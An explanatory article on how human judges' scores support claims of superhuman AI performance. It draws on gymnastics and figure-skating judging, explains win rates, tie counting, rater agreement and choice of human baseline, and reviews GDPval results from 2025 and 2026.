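# Claims of superhuman AI performance that rest on human judges' scores

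## How do human judges score AI systems and athletes?

Claims that an AI system performs as well as human professionals, or better, often rest on the opinions of people who have looked at the work of both. Here, a judge is anyone who scores or compares performances, whether at an Olympic final or in a company's test of its chatbot. Research papers also use the words rater, grader and annotator. A judged comparison is a test in which judges score the work of both an AI system and humans. Its human baseline is the human work and the people who produced it. Gymnastics and figure skating have relied on panels of judges for decades, and researchers have studied those panels closely.

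Many contests need no judges. A sprinter wins by reaching the line first, and the rules of chess determine whether a game is a win, a loss or a draw. A mathematical proof written in a formal computer language either passes the checking program or fails it. Ordinary software comes close to this. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 15 and 20, any answer other than 5 is wrong. Huyen recommends using a test of this sort, known as functional correctness, wherever one exists, but often there isn't one. Nobody can run an essay to see whether it is good, and even in chess it is harder to say how strong a single move was than who won the game.

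Gymnastics routines, skating programmes, essays and legal briefs all need a person to judge them. Briefs do have an outcome, since one side wins the case, but *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the writing. The side with the weaker brief may still win because it had better facts or because the law clearly favoured it, so a lawyer has to judge which brief is better.

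### Marks, choices and checklists

The most familiar way for judges to record their views is to give a mark on a scale. Skating judges grade a jump from −5 to +5, and the judges in *DARC* (2026), an evaluation of AI responses, marked their satisfaction from 0 to 10. Because each work gets its own mark, works can be compared even if nobody has seen them side by side. But judges use scales differently. One may give a 7 to work that another would give a 9, so an average of their marks reflects the judges' strictness as well as the quality of the work.

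Judges can instead pick the better of two works, usually with the option of a tie, so that nobody has to decide what a 7 means. According to Yang and colleagues, the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one on its own. But a comparison doesn't show how good either work is, since the winner may be excellent or just less bad. For this reason, *ResearchQA* (2025), a test of answers to scholarly questions, also let its experts answer "both bad".

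Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared marks with paired choices by having the same experts use both on the same 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts in each of three categories of painting gave marks from 1 to 5 and also made paired choices, 45,900 in all. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how closely the rankings matched, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for marks. But the choices produced rankings in arbitrary units, which could not be used to compare a landscape with a flower painting. To get a usable scale, the researchers had to anchor it to the marks for paintings on which the experts had closely agreed.

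The remaining format is a checklist of criteria, which the research literature calls a rubric. BigLaw Bench, a collection of legal tasks from the legal-technology company Harvey, has a rubric for every task. Lawyers wrote the rubrics, which add points for elements of substance, structure and style and subtract points for invented or irrelevant material. A rubric lets anyone see where a score came from, but its writers must foresee everything that matters. Yang and colleagues also note that a judge's overall impression tends to influence the scores for separate items, which is known as the halo effect. Some judging combines formats. Experts in *ResearchQA* used a five-point scale to rate how fully an answer covered each checklist item, and gymnastics judges work through a list of faults to arrive at a mark.

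### From a routine to a result

For a balance beam final at a continental championship, the 2026 *General Judges' Rules* of the Fédération Internationale de Gymnastique (FIG), the sport's world body, require two difficulty judges and five execution judges. The Olympics and world championships have seven execution judges. A reform after the 2004 Olympics introduced the separate panels and ended the perfect 10. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) describes how the two-panel system works.

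The difficulty judges identify what the gymnast attempted and add up the value of each element and combination from the Code of Points, a rulebook that FIG reissues after every Olympics. This difficulty score has no upper limit. A supervisor meanwhile works out her own difficulty score, and under FIG's *Appendix to the Codes of Points* (2026) she must enter it before she can see the panel's. In an apparatus final, a panel score at least 0.10 above hers or at least 0.50 below it blocks the result until officials have reviewed the video.

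The execution judges ignore the value of the elements. Each starts from 10 and deducts for faults, including a full point for a fall. The appendix gives sample marks of 7.9, 8.1, 8.8, 7.8 and 8.0. Dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the other three gives a trimmed mean of 8.0. A plain average of all five would be 8.12, so trimming has removed most of the effect of one generous judge. Adding the gymnast's difficulty score of 5.6 gives a result of 13.6, less any penalties, such as for exceeding the time limit. She may appeal against the difficulty score but not the execution score.

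The 8.8 mark stands, although it is 0.7 above the next highest. The system blocks an execution score when two judges are more than 2.00 apart. Otherwise, the head of the supervising jury steps in only when a mark is impossible under the rules, such as a 9.2 for a routine with a fall. Officials accept honest disagreement and deal with it through the arithmetic.

Figure skating similarly divides scoring between two panels. Under the International Skating Union's *Figure Skating Rules*, a three-person technical panel identifies each jump, spin or step sequence and decides its level of difficulty, by majority if necessary. Each element has a published base value. Up to nine judges grade how well the skater performed it, and the trimmed mean of their grades raises or lowers that value. The same judges also mark the whole programme for composition, presentation and skating skills, each on a scale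 from 0.25 to 10 in steps of 0.25. According to the skating site Golden Skate, the framework stays the same for the 2026–27 season, with some new element categories and adjusted values.

Programme marks in figure skating are the part of sport that most resembles essay judging. A fall is easy to identify, but the criteria for composition include "unity", and two experienced judges can disagree in good faith about how unified the same programme is.

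### From an AI deliverable to a win rate

In a hypothetical AI evaluation, a property manager with fifteen years' experience writes a letter answering a tenant's complaint about service charges and attaches a spreadsheet with the corrected sums. An AI system receives the same request and files and produces its own letter and spreadsheet. The organisers remove names, logos and file details, and label the two versions A and B. This step, called blinding, hides from judges which work came from the system and which from a human.

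Three other property managers, who did not help write either version, read the request, the files and both replies. The organisers shuffle the left-right order separately for each judge, as *DARC* did, so that a habit of favouring one position does not help either version. Each judge picks A, B or a tie, and gives a reason. Two prefer the system's version because its table is clearer, and the third chooses a tie. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ran blinded comparisons of this kind across 44 occupations in *GDPval*, but they warn that judges may still have recognised some systems by their style.

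One letter proves little, so the organisers repeat the exercise with other tasks until they have, say, 100 judgements. Suppose the system wins 40, ties 15 and loses 45. The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer the system's work, here 40%. Some researchers add the ties, which gives 55%. Others count each tie as half a win, which gives 47.5%. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), whose judge is itself an AI model, adds the ties in full and calls its figure a "win-tie rate". A win rate is almost meaningless unless the report explains how ties were counted. From the same 100 judgements, a company could truthfully report either that the system equalled or beat professionals most of the time, or that professionals beat the system more often than they lost to it.

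The system's score compares its work with one set of human work, so it would have been higher against a weaker set of property managers. Unlike the gymnast's 13.6, it doesn't measure a level of quality.

### Agreement and accuracy

Reliability is how far judges agree with one another, and with themselves on a second occasion. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports it in some detail for 5,651 pairs of texts. Three experts from a pool of 16 chose the better text in each pair. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The first figure flatters the experts, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A common correction, called kappa, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was available above chance:

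(0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, roughly what one would expect if agreement depends on how much of the work a judge can verify.

Validity is how far scores measure the quality they are meant to measure, and judges can agree on scores that aren't valid. Suppose three lawyers compare two memos on whether a client can end a lease early. Memo A is well presented and confident, but it relies on a decision that a higher court has since overturned. Memo B is plain and correct. None of the lawyers looks up the decision, and all three choose A, so a client who follows their choice loses the case. Yang and colleagues raise the general concern that judges may converge on surface cues that are only loosely connected with quality.

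Reliability is easy to calculate from the scores alone, but checking validity requires outside evidence, which is often missing. Even in gymnastics, nobody knows the true quality of a routine. FIG approximates it after a competition using outside panels and video, but not for every performance. Mercier and Heiniger built the statistical program that FIG uses to monitor its judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2018), they therefore used the median of the available marks as a substitute for the true score. This works well for finding a judge whose marks differ from the rest of the panel's, but it cannot reveal a fault that the whole panel missed.

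One way around this difficulty is to produce work of known quality. For each of 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, Yang and colleagues prompted one AI model to write at three intended levels of quality, then had practising lawyers judge the results both with checklists and by choosing between pairs. The ranking from the paired choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 would be a perfect match. The checklists had an average correlation of 0.150 and took more than twice as long. The gap is large, but it comes from these particular checklists and from quality differences created by prompting, so a comparison of human and AI work might not show the same gap.

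### What carries over from sport

Sport is useful here mainly because its scoring records are very good, whereas judged comparisons of AI seldom offer as much material. Several judges mark every performance under the same conditions, so a researcher can see how far each judge's mark departs from the others. Mercier and Heiniger had 78,696 marks for 11,940 performances in artistic gymnastics alone, from a single Olympic cycle. The International Skating Union publishes scoring data after each segment of a competition. In some events, such as the apparatus finals in gymnastics, athletes draw lots for their starting order, so the better ones are no more likely to go last. Joustra and colleagues set out to test whether late performers still receive higher marks on average. If they do, differences in ability are not the reason.

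Training is one obvious limit of the analogy. To officiate internationally, a gymnastics judge must pass an examination in every Olympic cycle. To reach the top category in the Olympic disciplines, a judge needs an "excellent" result in difficulty and experience at four or more international competitions. FIG can warn or exclude a judge for biased marking, even if the bias was unconscious. Nearly all international judges are former gymnasts, yet Mercier and Heiniger still found that some were better than others. The judges in *DARC* had a short training module and a calibration round in which they scored shared examples and received feedback. Professionals who judge AI work may know their trade just as deeply, but they have no code that specifies how many points to deduct for a vague paragraph.

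If trained judges with a rulebook show a bias, it seems fair to guess that judges without training or a rulebook will show it too, and more strongly. The same inference is less safe for lapses of attention, because a judge of documents can reread them, while an execution judge has to catch each fault as it happens.

Because the Code of Points defines good execution in gymnastics, a panel errs mainly by missing a fault or misapplying a rule. A legal memo has a purpose beyond scoring well, so a panel can follow its instructions faithfully and still err by preferring a memo whose argument would lose the case.

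Athletes are seldom anonymous, and judges can usually see which country they represent. In aerobic gymnastics, FIG deducts 0.3 points for a missing national emblem. The judges are also citizens of the countries whose federations they represent. In a judged comparison of AI, names can be removed from the work. Evidence from sport about favouritism towards compatriots or famous competitors therefore applies to AI only to the extent that judges know, or can guess, which version came from the machine.

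## What can "better than humans" mean when judges decide?

A judge's verdict can either determine whether a performance succeeds or only provide evidence that it did. A joke is meant to make people laugh, so the audience's laughter is the success. But if a colleague approves a radiologist's reading of a scan, that is only evidence that the reading is correct, because whether the patient has a tumour doesn't depend on what either of them thinks.

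We can tell the roles apart by asking whether all the judges could be wrong. Doctors can unanimously favour a mistaken diagnosis, mathematicians can accept a proof with a gap, and lawyers can approve a contract that a court later refuses to enforce. But if everyone in the audience laughed at a joke, it is hard to see how it could have failed to amuse them.

Whether a judge's score measures success directly or is only evidence of it depends on who is judging and what question they answer. A speech persuades if its listeners change their minds. A debating coach who gives it 9 out of 10 for persuasiveness is predicting how listeners will react, and the prediction can be wrong. A letter of condolence succeeds if it comforts the widow who receives it, and a psychologist's high mark is only evidence that it will. The same is true of ratings from strangers hired to evaluate such letters, even though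 success seems to depend only on the recipient's response.

"Superhuman" means something different in each role. A superhuman comedian would make its intended audience laugh more than any human comedian could. Researchers could establish this with a large enough sample of that audience, whose members wouldn't need to be able to write jokes. The claim would cover only that audience and the measured response, and a strong response isn't always a good result. A superhuman persuader might be excellent at convincing people of things that are false, and an AI that comforts people for one evening may not give them the longer-lasting comfort they wanted.

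A superhuman diagnostician would be right more often than any human doctor. Judges' preferences are evidence that a system has reached that level only to the extent that the judges can tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, which gets harder as the work moves beyond what they could do themselves. The system could lose most comparisons with doctors because it spotted diseases the judges never considered, or win most of them because its wrong diagnoses were well written.

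Some definitions mix the two roles. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a paper in game theory, calls a general AI system superhuman if it meets three conditions. It must outperform a representative rational player in at least one game, never do worse than that player in any game, and never play in a way that experts judge below average. The expert condition helps when one player's gain is not another's loss, because it isn't always clear what beating humans would mean in such games. Under this definition, a system could be superhuman even if experts rated its play as average in every game.

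### Translation and ice dance

Translation involves both roles. Readers want English that reads well, and a native reader's reaction nearly settles whether it does. They also want the English to mean what the Chinese original meant, and a satisfied reader may be badly mistaken about that.

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, announced that a Microsoft system had reached "human parity", which they defined as no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for the system's translations and for human ones. This definition treats the scores themselves as success, although they were the judges' estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, of how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of the source. Careless or unqualified judges therefore make parity easier to reach, because real differences in accuracy are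 less likely to produce statistically significant differences in their scores.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) retested the same system's translations in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. They asked professional translators whether the human or machine translation was more faithful to the Chinese, sometimes showing single sentences and sometimes whole news articles. On single sentences, the translators preferred the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On whole articles, they preferred the machine 37.0% of the time and the human 52.0%. In one article, the system called the same festival the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next, an inconsistency that a judge who sees only one of those sentences cannot notice.

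Läubli and colleagues had native English revisers judge fluency, and the revisers preferred the human translations even on single sentences. So on single sentences, the system matched humans on accuracy but was behind them on fluency. The judges' expertise also mattered. Two professional translators ranked the human version clearly ahead of the Microsoft system's. Three language-technology researchers, who were native Chinese speakers but not translators, showed no significant preference.

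In ice dance, officials can check on video whether both partners completed their turns, but they can't check in the same way whether the couple expressed the music. Judges must still apply the rulebook's criteria rather than reward whatever moved them, so their marks are partly a personal response and partly a finding about whether the programme met those criteria. If someone claimed that two robots had danced better than any human couple, video could support the technical part of the claim, but the artistic part would need a panel whose taste people accepted as the standard.

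People who collect judgements can decide how much personal taste to allow. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) discusses two approaches from research on language data. A descriptive approach encourages judges to express their own views, while a prescriptive one gives them guidelines that impose a single view. The execution panel in gymnastics is prescriptive, while a comedy audience is near the descriptive extreme.

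### Which humans?

"Better than humans" also doesn't specify which humans. A system could be better than the average person, the average expert, the best expert or every human, and these are different achievements. In specialist work, beating the average person means little, since the average person can't draft a contract or read a medical scan.

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed levels of performance for AI systems. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. "Expert" starts at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and "Exceptional" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. The paper gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that is superhuman at a single task.

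Other papers compare AI with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares artificial general intelligence, or AGI, with "a well-educated adult", while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest using a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) want a scale based on the whole world's population. Since nobody has tested everyone, they have a language model extrapolate from the people who took the tests. An ordinary tax lawyer's knowledge of tax law is extremely rare on such a scale, so a system could rank above nearly all of humanity in tax law and still be no better than an ordinary tax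 lawyer.

The human standard can vary within a single paper. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI systems on visual games and puzzles, uses four. For one set of games, the standard comes from first-time players who completed the level, excluding those who failed. For another, it comes from one of two computer science graduate students, the novice. For a third, it is the median score from a pool of 106 online participants. For the puzzles, it is the average accuracy of 16 adults with degrees.

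Results on Atari video games show how much the choice of human baseline matters, even when scores don't come from judges. Researchers usually reported results on a scale where 0% was random play and 100% was a human baseline from an early paper. The Rainbow system had a median of about 200% on that scale, so it typically beat random play by twice as much as the human did. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that human world records have a median of about 4,400% on the same scale. With the records as the 100% mark, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only 2 of 58 games.

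Later researchers claimed superhuman performance after their system beat the usual baseline in all 57 games of a standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejected the claim and argued that world records represent human ability better. Systems were improving by that standard too. Fan, Xiao and Huang (2021), in *GDI*, reported a system that had broken 22 of the records.

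World records are a very hard standard to meet, though, because a record is the best of many attempts, some several hours long. Researchers often stopped a system's game after 30 minutes, and Toromanoff and colleagues recommended averaging its score over 100 games. A system exactly as good as the record holder would miss the record on most attempts, just as the record holder does.

### From quality to win rate

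The same thing happens to win rates, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose that quality is a single number, and that the quality of human experts' work follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). The system's work varies just as much around an average of m, so it follows N(m,1). Suppose too that judges always pick the better work. Random mistakes would pull all the win rates given below towards 50%.

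Now take one piece of work from each side at random. The system's lead is the quality of its work minus the quality of the expert's, and its average is m. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the lead has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The system wins whenever its lead is above zero, which gives

win rate = Φ(m/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the system is exactly as good as the average expert, m is 0 and it wins half its pairings. If m is 1, the system's average work is better than 84% of the experts' work, but its win rate is only 76%, because both sides have good and bad days.

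Suppose instead that ten experts attempt each task and the judges compare the system's result only with the best of the ten. If m is 0, all eleven results come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The system wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%. A company could report a win rate of 50% or 9% for the same system with the same perfect judges.

The table shows the results of this arithmetic at the percentiles that Morris and colleagues use for their levels, assuming one piece of work per expert.

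| System's average work, relative to experts' work | m | Win rate against a random expert | Win rate against the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 82% | 42% |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 95% | 75% |

A system that wins 82% of its pairings against a random expert would still lose to the best of ten experts more than half the time. Its chance of beating the best of ten also depends on how consistent it is. A system that always produced work of exactly average expert quality would win half its pairings against a random expert, but it would beat the best of ten only when all ten produced below-average work, which happens 1 time in 1,024.

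Ten is an arbitrary number of experts to test, and "the best expert" tends to get better as researchers test more of them. On average, the best of 10 pieces of work is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is difficult to quantify, and use the 99th percentile for their most demanding example.

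No sample of people can show that a system is better than every human. If 5% of professionals are better than the system, a random sample of thirty has about a 21% chance of including none of them. Beating the best human also doesn't guarantee beating everyone else. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what it would mean for a chess program to defeat a world champion and then lose to an amateur. An average over many games could hide such a weakness.

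### How researchers treat the human side

Even after researchers have chosen which humans to test, they can get a poor performance out of them. Declerck and colleagues examined this problem in 2023, when specialised systems were outscoring humans on popular tests of language understanding. The best systems were ahead on six of the ten English-language tasks in SuperGLUE. Computers did the marking, but they used answer keys that depended on human judgements.

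Many of the comparisons were unequal. The systems took the full tests, while the humans usually answered a sample, which in one task was just 3% of the questions. The humans' declared pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and pay was not disclosed for one task with a suspiciously high human error rate. Some answer keys were wrong. One passage explained that shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but when the question asked whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, the key said "true". A careful reader is marked wrong on that question, but a system may match the key because it can learn accidental patterns that link the training questions to the test questions.

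Declerck and colleagues also objected to the assumption that every question has one true answer, since competent people sometimes read the same sentence differently. They concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, and that nobody could claim the opposite either. That conclusion covers only models that are now long out of date, but the same faults would spoil a comparison with any system.

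In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to 115 human baselines. They found that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI robustly, and they recommended ways to design, run and report baselines. Romero and colleagues, who cite this review, mention small or convenience samples, different test questions for humans and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. Readers of any "human" score need to know who took part, what incentive and how much time they had, and which tools they could use, because each can change the score.

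*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing AI experiments, took unusual care over all four. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same limits on time and computing power, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This standard is demanding because if two equally good experts attempted every task, each would set the baseline on only about half of them, so a system that matched the baseline throughout would be better than either expert.

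*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business tasks, also had two people attempt each task. Its system trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but a system exactly as good as both people would do so about two times in three. The likelihood is slightly higher here because the researchers averaged three of the system's attempts, which smoothed out its best ones. The result is therefore compatible with the system and the people being equally good, and the researchers found neither side consistently ahead.

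The people in *AppSci-Bench* could use an AI programming assistant, so the human baseline was people with access to AI. *TasteVal* gave its experts an AI coder but banned AI help with designing experiments or interpreting the results. Either rule can be right, depending on the claim. Morris and colleagues suggest giving people the tools they would have in practice. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

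A developer who chooses the baseline after seeing the scores can choose one that the system beat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to disclose whether they set their score thresholds, such as a human expert's score, before or after running the test. It also requires developers to include the human baseline in their own report, even if the test's creators have already published it.

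### The best human available

An employer might not care whether a system is superhuman, because drafting an ordinary contract doesn't require it. Clients usually get a typical lawyer rather than the best of ten, so a system that matched the typical lawyer at a much lower cost could transform the profession without beating its leading specialists. Morris and colleagues likewise expect that a general system at their "Competent" level, which requires only the median skilled adult's performance on most cognitive tasks, may bring rapid social change. The relevant figure here is a win rate against ordinary professionals, like the one Patwardhan and colleagues measured in *GDPval*.

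One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard* compares the best AI available at a particular time and place with the best human who is able to help there. Few would-be entrepreneurs can find an experienced co-founder, so an AI adviser might be useful to them even if it is worse than a good human one. The essay says that for many people who need a teacher, doctor or therapist, "the Best Available Human is nobody". Its author, writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, did not think AI could yet do any of those three jobs well or safely.

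Comparing a system with the help people would otherwise get is a sensible way to decide whether to use it, but it doesn't measure how good the system is. The same medical system could pass this test in a village without a doctor and fail it in a teaching hospital. Where people would otherwise have no help, a win rate against doctors doesn't show whether the system is better than nothing. Bad medical advice can be worse than none, so researchers would have to compare patients who used the system with patients who had no help.

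## Which AI systems have judges rated above professionals?

GDPval is OpenAI's test of how AI systems compare with experienced professionals at work done on a computer. It is named after gross domestic product because Patwardhan and colleagues chose the jobs by their economic weight. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors, concierges and private detectives, and the people in them together earn about $3 trillion a year.

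Professionals from those occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished piece of work, which the paper calls a deliverable. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded manual for booking members' accommodation. In another, a technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone and monitor. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

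Human judges have scored AI systems on a "gold" set of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. A judge from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks the deliverables without being told who made them. Each comparison takes more than an hour. For the main results, every system attempted each task three times, and three judges compared each attempt with the professional's version, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per system.

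However, all nine comparisons use the same human deliverable, so if the professional's work was unusually weak, the system has an advantage in every one. Extra judges and extra attempts make the estimate of the system's performance more certain, but they don't measure how well another professional would have done. A win therefore means that the system beat one piece of work by one experienced person, not that it beat the best person in the field.

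The blinding was also imperfect, because some systems wrote in recognisable ways. OpenAI's systems often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

### The first GDPval results

In the original paper of September 2025, the best system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Judges rated its work better than or equal to the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The figure was about 39% for OpenAI's own GPT-5 and about 12% for its older GPT-4o. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best systems were "approaching" industry experts, which is a fair description because none had yet beaten the professionals overall.

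Results varied widely by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) highlighted a chart from the paper in which Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% for PowerPoint presentations, 46% for PDFs and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text. GPT-5 did better on plain text, at 22%, but worse on Excel files, at 36%. PDFs, spreadsheets and a mixed "other" category made up more than 80% of deliverables, so the weak results on plain text had little effect on the overall score.

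The Decoder suggested that good layout and visuals had swayed the judges even when the content was no better. That is plausible, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, yet Claude scored higher overall. But the chart can't show whether this happened, because plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and ask for different things, so they may have been harder for AI. To separate the two explanations, judges would have to score the same content in both plain and formatted versions.

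Another experiment shows how much presentation could matter. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling it to convert its files to images, look at them and fix any faults. The prompt eliminated the squares, cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, with no change to the underlying model. Judges were right to mark down documents with black squares, since a client would have objected too, but a score that changes this easily is a poor measure of professional knowledge.

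Systems did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks became longer. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers shortened the requests in an earlier version of the gold set to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data. This was mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context, which professionals often have to do before they can start.

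### How far the judges agreed, and how bad the losses were

Human judges agreed with one another 71% of the time, almost the same rate as the experts who compared research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* (71.4%). That is a lot of disagreement between people in the same occupation comparing the same two documents, so a single verdict proves little. An average over many verdicts can still be informative if the judges' errors are not all in the same direction.

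In a follow-up, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts from the same occupation to rate how serious the failure was in cases where GPT-5 had lost the comparison. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The remaining ratings, a little under half, were "acceptable but subpar".

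A win rate counts all of these losses equally, but one dangerous error in a nurse's care plan may matter more to an employer than fifty slightly clearer spreadsheets. The experts rated only GPT-5's losses in this way, so their ratings can't show whether professionals made dangerous errors more or less often than GPT-5 did.

The paper also estimated how much time a system would save if a professional first checked its work and then redid the task whenever the work was not good enough. With M for the system's time, R for the time needed to review its work, H for the time a professional needs to do the task alone and w for the win rate, the expected time is

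M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a professional, but checking and redoing that work reduced the overall speedup to a factor of 1.12. Professionals using GPT-4o would have been slower than if they had worked alone. The estimate understates the benefit in one respect, because it assumes that a professional would start again even when the system's work was acceptable.

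### When systems passed the professionals

In December 2025, OpenAI announced for the first time that one of its models had reached the level of human experts. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking "beats or ties top industry professionals" in 70.9% of comparisons, according to expert human judges. An appendix reported that the model won 49.8% of comparisons outright, so 21.1% were ties and the professional won 29.1%.

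These figures support OpenAI's claim, but the 70.9% includes ties, so it should be compared with about 60.5% rather than 50%. Two equally good contestants who tied 21.1% of the time would each win about 39.5%, and so would each win or tie 60.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking was about ten points above that level. OpenAI also reported 61.0% with no ties allowed, close to the 60.4% that results from counting each tie as half a win. On that measure, 50% does mean the two sides are equal. The stronger GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74.1% of the time, won 60.0% outright, and scored 67.6% when ties were not allowed.

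The wording in the academic paper took longer to change. In the abstract published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues still described systems as "approaching" industry experts. On their poster for the conference, they wrote that updated systems "match or exceed expert-level deliverable quality", and that the best won or tied roughly 74% of the time.

Scores continued to rise in 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting ties as successes. The last column of the table below is 100% minus the percentage of wins and ties.

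| System | System wins or ties | System wins outright | Professional wins outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | not given | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | not given | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | not given | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | not given | 15.1% |

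The April figures are less informative than those from December because OpenAI did not separate wins from ties or say who did the judging. GPT-5.5 was still almost certainly ahead of the professionals, who won only 15.1% of comparisons. The two sides would be level only if about 70% of comparisons were ties. But readers can't tell from the published number whether GPT-5.5 won 80% of its comparisons or 60%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem on its GDPval page by charting outright wins by default and offering wins plus ties as an option.

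If GPT-5.5 worked as fast as GPT-5 and its output took as long to review, the formula for checking and redoing its work would give an expected time of about 175 minutes, most of it spent on review. That is less than half of the 404 minutes a professional needs alone.

GDPval supports the claim that, on self-contained computer tasks with full instructions, people in the same occupation preferred the best systems' deliverables to an experienced professional's more often than the reverse. The claim doesn't extend to whole jobs, because the tasks allow only one attempt, with no questions to a client and no feedback. They also exclude physical work, proprietary software and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. A high overall score doesn't show that a system is ahead in every occupation. In the original results, the best systems were close to the professionals in government, retail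 and wholesale trade but well behind in some other sectors.

### A leaderboard without humans

A score labelled "GDPval-AA" compares AI systems' work only with that of other AI systems, not with the professional's deliverable. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, produces the score using the same 220 gold tasks, and no human takes part in the judging. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each pair of submissions goes to one of three leading AI models, which ranks the two without knowing which systems produced them.

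The results are Elo-style ratings, named after the system used to rank chess players. Only the gap between two ratings matters, so Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about plus or minus 25 points, so the order of the three could easily be different.

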